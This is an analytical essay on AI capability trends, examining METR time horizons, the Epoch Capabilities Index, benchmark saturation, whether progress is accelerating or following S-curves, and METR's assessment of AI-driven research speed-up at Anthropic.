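OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) allows a rough check of METR's rate. From March to October, the estimated success rate of OpenAI's agents rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting METR's kind of curve to these two groups of tasks gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2 hours 10 minutes in October. That horizon doubled every five months, fairly close to METR's rate, but the 80% horizon rose only from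 about 13 minutes to 16.

Two groups of tasks are too few to fit a curve reliably, and the 80% points lie far outside the range of the data. Still, the calculation suggests how both sides could be right. OpenAI's agents seem to have improved quickly at long tasks without becoming much more dependable at short ones. This may be because shortening a task doesn't help much if the model is bad at that kind of work. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models.

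### One score from 41 benchmarks

Benchmarks tend to become too easy within one to three years, according to Epoch AI, so no single one covers the period from GPT-4 to the models of late 2026. The ECI joins 41 of them together. For each benchmark it uses a curve of the form

score = 1/(1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply scores rise with capability. Epoch knows only the scores. It estimates all the values of C, D and a together, choosing those that best reproduce the results.

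The comparison works because the same AI models take several benchmarks. In Epoch's data, one version of GPT-5 mini scored 78% on practice problems for a school mathematics contest and 19% on FrontierMath, a much harder benchmark. The statistical model uses results like these to estimate how much harder one test is than the other. It can then compare an old AI model that took only the easy test with a new one that took only the hard test.

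The resulting numbers have no natural unit. If Epoch added 10 to every capability and every difficulty, the formula would predict the same scores. Epoch could also stretch the scale, as long as it reduced each a to match. GPT-5 is 1.05 points above GPT-4 on the scale in Ho and colleagues' original paper, but about 24 points above it on the ECI. Epoch calls an ECI value "an abstract number", so it makes no sense to say that a model at 150 is 20% more capable than one at 125.

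A one-point gain on the ECI multiplies the odds of success on a given benchmark by e^a, where a is constant for that benchmark. This makes the ECI a logarithmic scale, like Elo ratings in chess.

| Model | Released | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 169 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 174 |

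The first three values come from Epoch's earlier tables. The last two come from Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, who report that Fable 5.2 scored above the trend for recent models but caution that it is only one data point. OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). That is slightly faster than the 14 points a year on Epoch's public index.

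Small differences of this kind are hard to interpret because scores change between editions. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gave Astra a score of 166, three points below the later figure. If GPT-5's score stayed at 150, the best score rose between the two models by about 15 points a year using the earlier figure, which is close to Epoch's trend, or by about 18 using the later one, which is well above it.

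Epoch has since adopted a Bayesian method, which assigns probabilities to the possible values of each score. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) explains that this method estimates uncertainty better and allows direct comparisons between models. Epoch now gives Astra a 99% chance of being more capable than Claude Fable 5.1, but only a 72% chance of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5. For models stronger than GPT-4, the new method changed scores by only about one point on average.

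The two measures agree fairly well. Naam cites a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. If the ECI rises 14 points a year, the horizon would double every 130 days, almost exactly METR's rate since 2023. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the rule is based on the same models that METR tested, and both measures rely heavily on programming.

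### How quickly hard tests run out

FrontierMath's hardest level, Tier 4, consists of research-level mathematics problems. When Epoch launched it in July 2025 with 50 problems, the best model solved about 5%. QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026 and then solved the last problem no AI had solved. Epoch declared the tier saturated 14 months after its launch.

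The two scores come from different sets of problems. Epoch found errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and released a corrected version of the benchmark in June 2026, with 43 problems in the new Tier 4. A model that solves a faulty problem correctly can still lose the point, so the original set probably understated what models could do. But the corrections alone could hardly explain a rise from 5% to 97.6%.

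Scores rose faster on ARC-AGI-3, which puts a model in unfamiliar, game-like environments without instructions, so the model has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, says people can solve every environment. When it released the test in March 2026, the best frontier model scored 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September.

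On the same day, Astra scored 99.9% with a different harness, the software that passes information between the model and the test. This harness used OpenAI's methods for managing which information stays available to the model during a long session. The foundation treats 62.7% as the figure to compare with other models. The difference between the two scores reflects the change in harness, not progress over time. On the comparable figures, the best score rose by about 62 percentage points in six months.

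Such steep rises can happen while overall capability improves steadily. The formula for the ECI implies that as capability grows, benchmark scores rise slowly at first, quickly in the middle and slowly again near 100%. Epoch AI notes that on benchmarks with a steep curve, a small gain in ability raises the score a lot. Test designers also choose problems that current models fail, so the recorded scores usually start just before the steep part. Tier 4 went from nearly impossible to nearly solved while the best ECI score rose by 16 to 19 points, close to its usual pace. ARC-AGI-3 is better evidence of unusually fast progress, but developers may have trained for this kind of test once it became prominent.

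### A new leader every seven weeks

Epoch counted 17 changes in which model led its index between February 2024 and June 2026, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks. Astra led for a little longer, from 3 September to the release of Fable 5.2 on 9 November.

How often the best score rises depends partly on how many companies are close to the front. Suppose it rises 14 points a year. If one company is far ahead and releases a model each January, the best score rises once a year, by 14 points. If three companies each release two models a year at different times, and each release beats the last, it rises six times a year, by an average of about 2.3 points. Capability improves at the same speed in both cases.

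If the top score rises 14 points a year and a new model takes the lead every seven weeks, each new leader beats the previous one by less than two points on average. Epoch's two scores for Astra differ by three points, so some changes of lead may be measurement error.

Different indexes also rank different models first. While Astra led the ECI, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index ranked Claude Opus 5.5 first in late September and later Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. Claude Fable 5.2 then took the lead with a score of 65, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. That index had at least two changes of leader in a period when the ECI had one.

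### Mostly code and mathematics

Developers have prioritized programming and mathematics partly because computers can check the answers, which suits reinforcement learning. Checkable answers also make these subjects convenient for benchmarks. Epoch AI warns that the faster progress it found on such measures may not extend to work that is harder to check.

Even within these subjects, a combined score hides differences between fields. Epoch also calculates a score for each field, and in Lee's comparison, Astra led in mathematics with 170 but trailed Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering, 164 to 167. The overall ranking therefore depends on how many benchmarks from each field Epoch includes.

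METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimated time horizons for other kinds of task, including self-driving and operating a computer through its screen. These trends were also roughly exponential, which broadens the evidence for exponential progress, but the horizons themselves differed greatly and the data were often poorer than for software. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude.

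METR's original tasks also had clearer instructions and more definite tests of success than most jobs, and models did worse on the messier tasks. Performance fell substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of using an automatic test. For its November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, Newsroom America reports. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

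Epoch found a similar shortfall when it tested six models, including the two with the highest ECI scores, on real tasks from its own staff. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*).

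## Is the recent speed-up a lasting acceleration, a single jump or part of an S-curve?

METR's time horizon and the ECI have both risen faster since 2024 than before. Progress may keep speeding up, as Kurzweil and Good expected. Or a new way of training models may have raised the rate of progress once, and the rate will now stay at its new level. The new method may also follow an S-curve, with progress slowing again once developers have exhausted it. Machine intelligence would improve ever faster only in the first case, but two years of data look much the same in all three.

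### Eight curves tested on four measures

In April 2026, Epoch AI tested for acceleration by fitting eight curves to four measures of capability: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML V2, a benchmark in which models write machine-learning code.

| Curve | Capability at time t | Rate of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | a + bt | Constant |
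| Two separate lines | One line for reasoning models, one for all others | Constant within each group |
| Bent line | a + bt, with at most one change of slope | Changes once at most |
| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c ln t) | Rises slowly |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | Rises |
| Exponential | a + be^(ct) | Rises by the same percentage each year |
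| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t₀ − t) | Becomes infinite at t₀ |

Epoch used the logarithm of METR's horizon, so a straight line on that measure means the horizon itself grew exponentially, and an exponential curve means it grew double-exponentially. None of the eight curves is an S-curve, so the study can show whether progress sped up but provides little evidence about whether a ceiling is near.

A curve with more adjustable numbers can usually fit the past better, so Epoch judged the curves by how well they predicted data they had not seen. For the ECI, it fitted each curve to the models released up to June 2024 and measured its prediction error over the next six months. It then repeated this, adding one model at a time, until it reached the end of the data. Epoch also tried shorter and longer forecasts, and four ways of preparing the data. One of the four drew straight lines between successive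 record scores, so that frequent releases would not look like fast progress.

On three of the four measures, progress had clearly sped up. Separate lines for reasoning models and other models predicted results best, with reasoning models starting higher and improving two to three times as fast. On the fourth measure, WeirdML V2, a single line predicted best. That benchmark allows a model five attempts to submit working code, without outside tools, and Epoch suggests that developers haven't trained models for such conditions. It also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a change of pace would be hard to detect.

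If the two lines are right, a change of method raised the rate of progress once. Epoch can't tell which part of the change mattered most, because within a few months developers began using more reinforcement learning, training models to write out their reasoning, and spending more compute on each answer. A single switch to a higher constant rate is different from a rate that rises continuously, so for progress to keep accelerating, developers would need to find more changes like this one.

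The comparison unfairly favoured the two lines, though, because Epoch chose to separate reasoning models after seeing how well they had done, while the date of the bent line's change was estimated from the scores alone. Several smoothly accelerating curves also predicted individual measures well, so the study doesn't rule out continuous acceleration. The three measures that sped up also overlap too much to count as independent evidence.

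### The bend in April 2024

An earlier Epoch AI analysis, using data up to December 2025, fitted a bent line to 17 record-setting ECI scores. The best fit rose 8.3 points a year until 8 April 2024 and 15.5 points a year afterwards, which Epoch rounds to a 90% acceleration. The 90% interval for the ratio of the two rates is 1.3 to 3.1, so it is fairly certain that progress sped up, but the size of the speed-up is uncertain. Epoch also found a smaller speed-up of 40% in METR's time horizon, starting in October 2024. The analysis did not compare the bent line with a smooth exponential.

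The April date is five months before OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, but it is not good evidence that progress sped up before they arrived. The method probably explains the early date. Epoch required the two parts of the line to meet, so the fit could not include a sudden jump. In Epoch's later fit with two separate lines, the reasoning line was already 4.7 points above the other one on 12 September 2024, a gain that would have taken about nine months at the old rate. If both lines are extended backwards, they cross in early February 2024, so a bent line fitted to such a jump would bend some months too early.

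The later fit comes from an Epoch AI update, which used data up to 1 September 2026. The best reasoning models improved by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for the others. All 13 record-setting reasoning models were within about two points of a straight line. The best score rose by 14.8 points a year from o1-mini to GPT-5, and by 14.9 from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026.

Those figures suggest a constant rate, but the result depends somewhat on where one divides the record. A line through the first seven of these models rises about 13 points a year, and a line through the last seven rises about 18. The difference could be a mild acceleration, but it could also be chance, because the 90% interval for a typical score extends two or three points either side and no model beat Fable 5 for almost three months.

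### Reasoning as a second S-curve

The speed-up from a change of method can also be temporary. Matheus Popst, commenting on the Alignment Forum, suggests that this happened when AI companies expanded expensive methods they had hardly used before. For example, if reinforcement learning starts at 1% of the compute used for pre-training and grows tenfold a year relative to it, the two are equal after two years. Further growth at that speed would soon require the whole training budget to grow almost as fast. Popst also argues that the ECI sped up at least 18 months before AI gave researchers much help with coding, so AI-assisted research is unlikely to have caused the change in 2024.

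Ge and colleagues built a model of this kind in February 2026. They treat the basic language model and its ability to reason as two technologies that multiply each other's effect:

h = γ₁ × b(d) × (1 + γ₂ × r(d))

where h is the 50% time horizon, d is the release date, b is the basic ability and r is the reasoning ability. For a model without reasoning, r is zero. The constants γ₁ and γ₂ set the scale of each part. Both b and r follow S-curves:

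b(d) = σ(δ₁d + δ₂) and r(d) = σ(θ₁d + θ₂), with σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Each curve rises fastest at its midpoint, where it has reached half its ceiling. When the curves are fitted to METR's results for 15 leading AI models up to November 2025, the midpoint for basic ability falls on 21 November 2024 and the midpoint for reasoning on 6 June 2026. On this account, reasoning became the main source of progress just as gains in basic ability began to slow, and the combined growth looked exponential. The fitted model's forecast stays close to METR's exponential trend until about 3 July 2026 and then levels off.

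The paper measures how well each curve fits by its mean squared error. Taking the square root gives a typical error in minutes.

| Curve | Typical error |
|---|---|
| One S-curve | 5 minutes |
| Two S-curves multiplied | 14 minutes |
| METR's exponential | 18 minutes |
| Two exponentials multiplied | 54 minutes |

This comparison is less favourable to S-curves than it seems, because squared errors in minutes depend almost entirely on the newest models. A curve that predicts double GPT-4's actual horizon of about five minutes adds only 29 to the total squared error, while missing GPT-5's 137 minutes by 20% adds about 750. METR fitted its exponential to the logarithm of the horizon, which gives both models equal weight.

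The last row shows a more serious problem. The two-exponential version has a typical error three times as large as that of METR's curve, yet it should be able to fit at least as well, because a single exponential is a special case of two exponentials multiplied together, with the reasoning part close to zero. The difference must come from the fitting method, since the researchers fitted that version to models' success on individual tasks, not to the horizons in the comparison. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparisons are not fair and that their models have more adjustable numbers.

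### How the S-curve forecasts did

New models exceeded the single S-curve's ceiling almost immediately. The curve's midpoint was 6 June 2025, when the longest horizon in METR's results was o3's 91 minutes. An S-curve of this kind reaches half its ceiling at its midpoint, so the ceiling must have been roughly three hours. Claude Opus 4.5 came out five days after the last model in the dataset and had a horizon of 289 minutes on the same tasks. The confidence interval for that result was very wide, but Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026. METR's new tasks raised recent horizons by far too little to explain a horizon four times the ceiling.

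The model with two S-curves is harder to test, because it differs from METR's exponential only after July 2026. Extending the long-run exponential from the last model in the dataset gives a horizon of about six hours by that date. Opus 4.6 had twice that in February, so both forecasts were too low. The reasoning curve could at most double the horizon after its midpoint in June. If basic ability had nearly stopped improving by then, the horizon would level off at no more than about 12 hours, but METR measured Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more in March.

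METR's measurements became unreliable just when the two forecasts were due to diverge, but the ECI provides some evidence about the following months. The best ECI score rose from about 162 in June to 174 in November, so progress had not levelled off by then.

Some evidence also suggests that basic ability was not levelling off. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* tested Astra on problems it had to answer without writing out its reasoning. The researchers roughly estimated its 50% horizon at between 8 minutes and an hour, and probably 15 to 40 minutes. Using data up to April 2026, they had predicted that such horizons could exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and reach about 30 minutes by the end of the decade. The estimate is imprecise because Astra solved nearly all of their tasks. Practice at written reasoning may also improve the answers a model gives without it, in which case the test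 does not measure basic ability alone. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with a plateau.

Ge and colleagues could reply that developers found another breakthrough, since their model predicts a plateau only if breakthroughs stop. That reply is reasonable, but it makes the hypothesis much harder to test, because anyone can explain continued growth by adding another S-curve afterwards. To make a prediction, the model would have to identify the next technology in advance or estimate how often new ones arrive.

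### How large an acceleration must be to show up

Ho and colleagues used simulated data to test how quickly an acceleration could be detected with a capability index. In a typical simulation, they generated 600 models over ten years, with capability rising by 0.55 units a year until 2027 and then faster. They gave each model noisy scores on a random quarter of 30 benchmarks and estimated capability from the scores alone. They then fitted a bent line to the best models and counted an acceleration as detected if the slope was sufficiently larger after the bend than before it.

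With a realistic amount of noise, the method detected a doubling of the rate within two to three months when all models sped up. It detected larger accelerations only slightly sooner. Noise affected detection time the most. Raising it from half the baseline level to four times that level made detection take about four times as long. Detection was also slower if only a quarter of the models sped up, as might happen if one company pulled ahead.

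The method also raised false alarms in 38% of the simulations with no acceleration. If the chance of a real acceleration were one in four beforehand, and the method never missed one, an alarm would raise that chance to only 47%. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend using the method to flag possible accelerations for further study. In the real data, they found a bend in April 2024, when the rate of progress rose 1.95-fold, just under the twofold threshold they had set.

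A gradual acceleration would take much longer to notice than a sudden doubling of the pace. By chance alone, a single new model might score about four points off Epoch's trend line on the ECI. If the pace rose from 14 points a year to 28, scores would be four points above the old trend in under four months, but if it rose only to 17, reaching that gap would take 16 months.

### The jump at Claude Mythos Preview

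Measurements differ on whether Claude Mythos Preview marked the start of a new acceleration in spring 2026. On Anthropic's version of the ECI, it represented about six months of progress in two, but outside estimates put it at about 161 on Epoch's index, close to the trend. Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, suspects that Anthropic's index includes more programming and other multi-step tasks. A commenter replied that the outside estimates used Anthropic's scores converted to Epoch's scale. If so, the two results can be reconciled, because Mythos was a large jump for Anthropic, whose earlier models had been behind the leaders, but did not put the whole field ahead of its trend.

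Todd considers four explanations for the jump. The first is that it was a fluke, or that Anthropic was catching up. The second is that Anthropic increased its training compute by an unusually large amount. Mythos cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which suggests it was about five times as large. An increase like that brings progress forward, but a company can't keep repeating it.

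The third explanation is that models are learning general skills, such as planning and correcting their own mistakes. A system that can manage a project lasting several weeks might then need little more to manage one lasting months, and its time horizon would grow superexponentially. A commenter objected that people don't work this way, since a junior programmer who reliably completes projects lasting several weeks can't yet direct a large one lasting several years. The objection weakens the argument, although a model's weaknesses may differ from a junior programmer's.

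Todd's fourth explanation is that AI had tripled the pace of Anthropic's research by making its researchers more productive. Staff reported that Opus 4.6 typically doubled their productivity and that Mythos quadrupled it. Todd doubts these figures because METR had found that programmers greatly overestimated how much AI helped them. He cites an estimate by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, that the true gain was about 1.6-fold. Since research also needs compute, Todd calculates that such a gain would make overall progress only 1.2 times as fast. Anthropic estimates that even a fourfold gain in productivity would make progress less than twice as fast. The researchers also had to rely mostly on older, weaker models while building Mythos.

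Todd finds the first two explanations most plausible, and the evidence since then mostly supports him. He said one sign of a real acceleration would be the next one or two major models also scoring above the ECI trend. GPT-5.5 Pro, released in April, was 1.6 points above it, and Claude Fable 5, released in June, was 0.5 points above, both well within the usual scatter. He also guessed that Mythos would have a 50% time horizon of about 40 hours. Globaia puts the longest horizon on METR's chart in April at roughly 17 hours, though that figure is imprecise. Faster research may explain more of the progress later in the year, since METR estimated in November that progress at Anthropic had about doubled.

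Todd's revenue figures show how a total can accelerate when none of its parts does. The combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at a rate of eightfold a year in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold. As Anthropic became a larger part of the total, the combined growth rate moved towards Anthropic's. If each company kept growing at its own rate, the acceleration would end once Anthropic made up nearly all of the revenue.

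### Why a chain of S-curves can look exponential

Suppose that each new method multiplies the time horizon by eight over 18 months and then stops helping, and that developers find another just as the last one stops. The horizon then doubles every six months on average. On a logarithmic chart, it rises in rounded steps around a straight line. With a new model every few weeks and errors as large as METR's, the steps would be very hard to see. GPT-5's confidence interval ran from about 2 to 8 hours, which is two doublings.

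The growth stays exponential only if new methods keep arriving. Ge and colleagues prove that when several S-curves with evenly spaced midpoints are multiplied together, all of them contribute to growth before the first midpoint, and the growth rate then falls by an equal step each time one levels off. With four technologies, the rate goes from 4 to 3, 2, 1 and finally zero. Growth from a fixed set of technologies therefore slows long before it stops. If developers found new methods faster and faster, or each new method had a larger effect than the last, the same process would produce a lasting acceleration.

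Future ECI scores should eventually distinguish these possibilities, but some would become visible much sooner than others. The table starts from a gain of 14 points in the first year.

| Yearly gain after the first year | Total after 2 years | Total after 4 years |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at 14 points | 28 | 56 |
| Rises by a fifth each year | 31 | 75 |
| Halves each year | 21 | 26 |

After two years, the accelerating path is only three points above the constant one, which is too small a gap to be sure of. The slowing path is seven points below it. A plateau would therefore be easier to detect than a mild acceleration, which might take three or four years to confirm.

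Data on compute and training methods could give an answer sooner. Popst's explanation would gain support if progress slows when spending on reinforcement learning can no longer outgrow the rest of the training budget. The case for a lasting acceleration would be stronger if the ECI rises faster while compute grows at the same rate and developers use much the same methods. Long-running benchmarks in subjects where computers can't easily check the answers would also help. If progress sped up only in checkable work, that would suggest the change in training was the cause.

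Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November 2026, about six points above Epoch's trend line and at the very top of the range in which Epoch expected 90% of new leading models to fall. Epoch had slightly changed its scoring method by then, so the comparison is approximate. If the next few leading models return to the old line, the score was probably a fluke or an early arrival of progress that was coming anyway. If they stay about six points above it, capability jumped once without a change in the rate of progress. If the gap keeps widening, the rate has risen again.

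## Is AI already speeding up AI research?

Claude Fable 5.2's high score may mean that progress has sped up again, but a score cannot reveal the cause. The cause matters for Good's argument, because his intelligence explosion begins only when AI systems help to build better ones. Most of the relevant evidence is inside the companies that make frontier models. Anthropic let METR examine much of its own, and the result, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), appeared on 5 November. (R&D is research and development.)

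METR's staff concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had before October 2025, and that the company's use of AI probably caused most of the speed-up. The evidence for the faster pace is much stronger than the evidence for its cause.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The assessment ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026. METR put the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff on it, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on training compute, algorithmic efficiency, headcount and the number of code changes, and internal documents about research that AI had done on its own. They also interviewed about 15 key employees, but not on the most sensitive topics. The blogger thezvi quotes METR's summary of this access in *AI R&D Is Accelerating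 Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. In a few cases Anthropic withheld relevant information that it considered too sensitive to share.

In exchange, Anthropic could remove anything non-public from the published version. METR could disclose that Anthropic had removed material and whether METR's conclusions depended on it. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the decision in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the cuts make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would help other developers go faster.

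McCandlish's reason is plausible, but METR acknowledged that the public must still rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal. It also reported that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even someone who had seen all of it might not have reached METR's conclusions.

KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it access to their models. Anthropic had more at stake, since it was preparing to sell shares to the public that month. Investors might welcome evidence of fast progress and dislike evidence of danger, so it is unclear which way the company's interests would have biased its cuts.

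### 1.9 times the old pace

METR used the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, to compare how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025. Scores rose 1.9 times as fast after that date, so the company was making about 23 months of progress, at its old pace, each year.

| Estimate | Pace compared with earlier |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, on releasing Claude Opus 5.5 | At least 1.5x |
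| Anthropic, on releasing Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7x |
| METR, main calculation | 1.9x (95% interval 1.5x to 2.8x) |
| METR, other ways of doing the calculation | 1.1x to 2.9x |
| METR, overall judgement | About 2x; 1.3x or 3x would be no surprise |

METR's figure is higher than Anthropic's 1.7 because METR included newer models that Anthropic had not released, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains. Three of them were codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Anthropic finished training Model 2 in July, Model 3 in August or September, and Model 4 in September or October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*.

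The result depends heavily on the unreleased models. thezvi concedes that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could argue that progress jumped once, at Claude Mythos Preview, and then continued at its old rate. He thinks the unreleased models rule that out. They do make it less likely, but the newest points strongly influence a line that covers only one year, and outsiders cannot test these models.

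The 95% interval shows only how far the estimate might move by chance if METR's method is right. Changing the method moved the estimate further, down to 1.1 in one case, which would mean almost no acceleration. METR's overall judgement is therefore the more useful summary. It covers only well-specified tasks, and most but not all of the project's staff agreed with it.

Most of METR's staff reached this view after expecting something else. METR explained that a large acceleration would normally be surprising because research has diminishing returns and progress depends on compute, so other inputs would have to grow remarkably fast to compensate. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. These researchers could still be wrong, but they were not looking for confirmation of what they already believed.

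### Why METR thinks AI is responsible

A company could speed up its progress by increasing its training compute faster than before. Steady growth in compute brings only steady gains in capability. METR had Anthropic's figures for training compute and was confident that growth had not accelerated, so it rejected this explanation.

A rough calculation suggests that METR is right. On Ho and colleagues' scale, capability rises by 0.57 points a year when compute grows 5-fold a year and methods improve 6-fold a year. If methods kept improving at that rate, compute would have to grow about 100-fold in a year to raise capability 1.9 times as fast. The total computing power of AI chips sold has been growing only 2.5-fold a year. The formula describes older models, and reinforcement learning may turn compute into capability at a different rate, but the gap between 100-fold and 2.5-fold is very large.

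METR's finding also weakens one of Todd's explanations for the jump at Mythos, that Anthropic had made an unusually large increase in training compute. Such an increase could still explain much of that one model's lead over its predecessor, but compute could explain a whole year of faster progress only if it had grown faster throughout that year.

If compute did not cause the acceleration, the obvious alternative explanation is better research. Anthropic's researchers were using AI much more than before, and in interviews and surveys they described large benefits. METR found their answers hard to interpret but consistent with AI having doubled the pace of progress. Its best guess was that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. EconoTimes reports that METR had no decisive evidence for this share, and that Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much AI had contributed.

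The 80% is AI's share of the increase in Anthropic's pace of progress, not of all its progress. If the pace has risen from 1 to 2, AI accounts for 0.8 of the increase and other causes for 0.2. Without AI the pace would be 1.2, so AI is making progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. By the same calculation, the factor is about 1.2 if the pace has risen only to 1.3, and about 2.1 if it has risen to 3. Even someone who accepts the 80% should therefore be quite unsure how much AI speeds up progress.

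METR thought that causes other than AI probably played a large part in the acceleration of late 2025, and that AI's contribution has grown since. One would expect this growth if better models help more, but it also means the main evidence that AI is the cause comes from less than a year of research.

AI is helping people do this research but has not replaced them. Anthropic's staff told METR that the speed-up came mainly from AI assisting people, with some signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger role. AI systems had not yet carried out major, high-impact parts of model training on their own. The process METR found is closer to the one Kurzweil described, in which engineers use the latest tools to build the next ones, than to Good's idea of a machine that designs its successor.

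### How the estimate could be wrong

Computers can check the answers to most tasks in the AECI. Anthropic's progress may have sped up on such tasks but not on work that needs judgement, which models still did poorly in METR's November update.

METR also raised the possibility that developers tune their models to the benchmarks, so that scores rise faster than ability. But tuning can explain the acceleration only if it has increased since October 2025. If tuning had inflated progress by the same proportion in both periods, the ratio between them would still be 1.9. Outsiders could test whether tuning has increased by giving Anthropic's old and new models tasks that the company had never seen.

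Anthropic's earlier progress may have been unusually slow, which would make a normal pace look fast. Suppose the best models across all companies had been gaining 14 points a year, while Anthropic's had been gaining only 10. If Anthropic then gained 19 points in a year, its pace would be 1.9 times its own earlier pace but only about 1.4 times that of the leaders. Part of the speedup would be Anthropic catching up, whereas the wider argument about machine intelligence concerns progress at the frontier.

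A single jump is harder to reconcile with the numbers. On Anthropic's index, Mythos represented about six months of progress at the old rate in only two months, a gain of four months. Anthropic gained about 11 months over the whole year, so Mythos could account for a little over a third of the extra progress, and the rest must have come from other models. If the next few models return to the old rate, METR's estimate will fall, because each year of ordinary progress will dilute the effect of the fast year.

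METR also gave reasons its estimate might be too low. Some of the growth rates it examined had risen further in recent months, which an average over the whole year would partly miss. AECI scores have sometimes understated how much a new model could do in real work. If Anthropic automates more of its research, progress could speed up again. METR saw no sign of a bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would prevent further progress within a year, but it was not confident about this because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the assessment.

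In September 2026, Ramez Naam had argued in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* that the pace of progress had not risen, and he read OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. METR's assessment answers his argument on benchmark scores, because it includes models he could not have known about. It does not answer his point about real research, since a higher AECI score need not mean a model is more useful to a scientist. OpenAI's later figures partly answer that point. By October its agents were succeeding at about twice as many two-to-four-hour research tasks as in March, although Naam's later objection about their reliability still stands.

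### Productivity, code and progress

AI can speed up research in at least three senses. It can make individual researchers more productive, increase the amount of code they produce, or raise the pace at which the company's models improve. Companies often publish figures for one of these that readers take for another. METR's figure of 1.9 describes only the third.

In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's developers merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Managers estimated that Claude wrote more than 90% of all code, including scripts and experiments, according to The Decoder. Anthropic called the eightfold increase "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain".

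Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to work out what eight times as much code implies. He assumed that each line was as good and as concise as before, and then applied several standard economic models. All of them implied that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' effective output. A simple model of this kind shows why the result is so much smaller than eight. Suppose that

research output = (code)^s × (other work)^(1−s)

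where s is the importance of code. If code rises eightfold and other work stays the same, output rises by 8^s. That is 2x if s is a third and 2.8x if s is a half. When code becomes cheap, people write more of it, including code that they would not have considered worth the trouble before.

This result depends heavily on the assumption about quality. If Claude writes three lines where a person would have written one, the true increase in code is about 2.7-fold, and with s at 0.5, output rises only 1.6-fold. Kwa stressed that the conclusion was his own and that others at METR disagreed.

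Researchers' reports of their own productivity have often been inaccurate. METR tested experienced open-source developers between February and June 2025 and found that they took about 20% longer to finish tasks when they used AI tools (METR 2026). It began a new experiment in August with more developers and better tools, but later decided that the data were unreliable. Many developers had refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, even on only some of their tasks.

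Developers' refusal to take part probably biased the measured speed-up downwards. Suppose half of all developers work 50% faster with AI and the other half gain nothing. If everyone in the first half refuses, the experiment will find no benefit. The refusals are some evidence that AI had become more useful, but they do not show by how much.

METR therefore turned to a survey, despite the weaknesses of that method. In May 2026, METR (2026) reported that respondents thought AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable at the median, and three times as fast. Speed can rise more than value because people may use AI to finish many small tasks that add little. Respondents put the gain in value at 1.3x in March 2025 and 2x in March 2026, an increase of about half, and expected it to grow by only a quarter, to 2.5x, by March 2027. They reported a gain for March 2025 even though METR's experiment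 had found a slowdown in that period. The two groups were different, so the results can both be right, but the mismatch is a reason to treat the other survey answers with caution.

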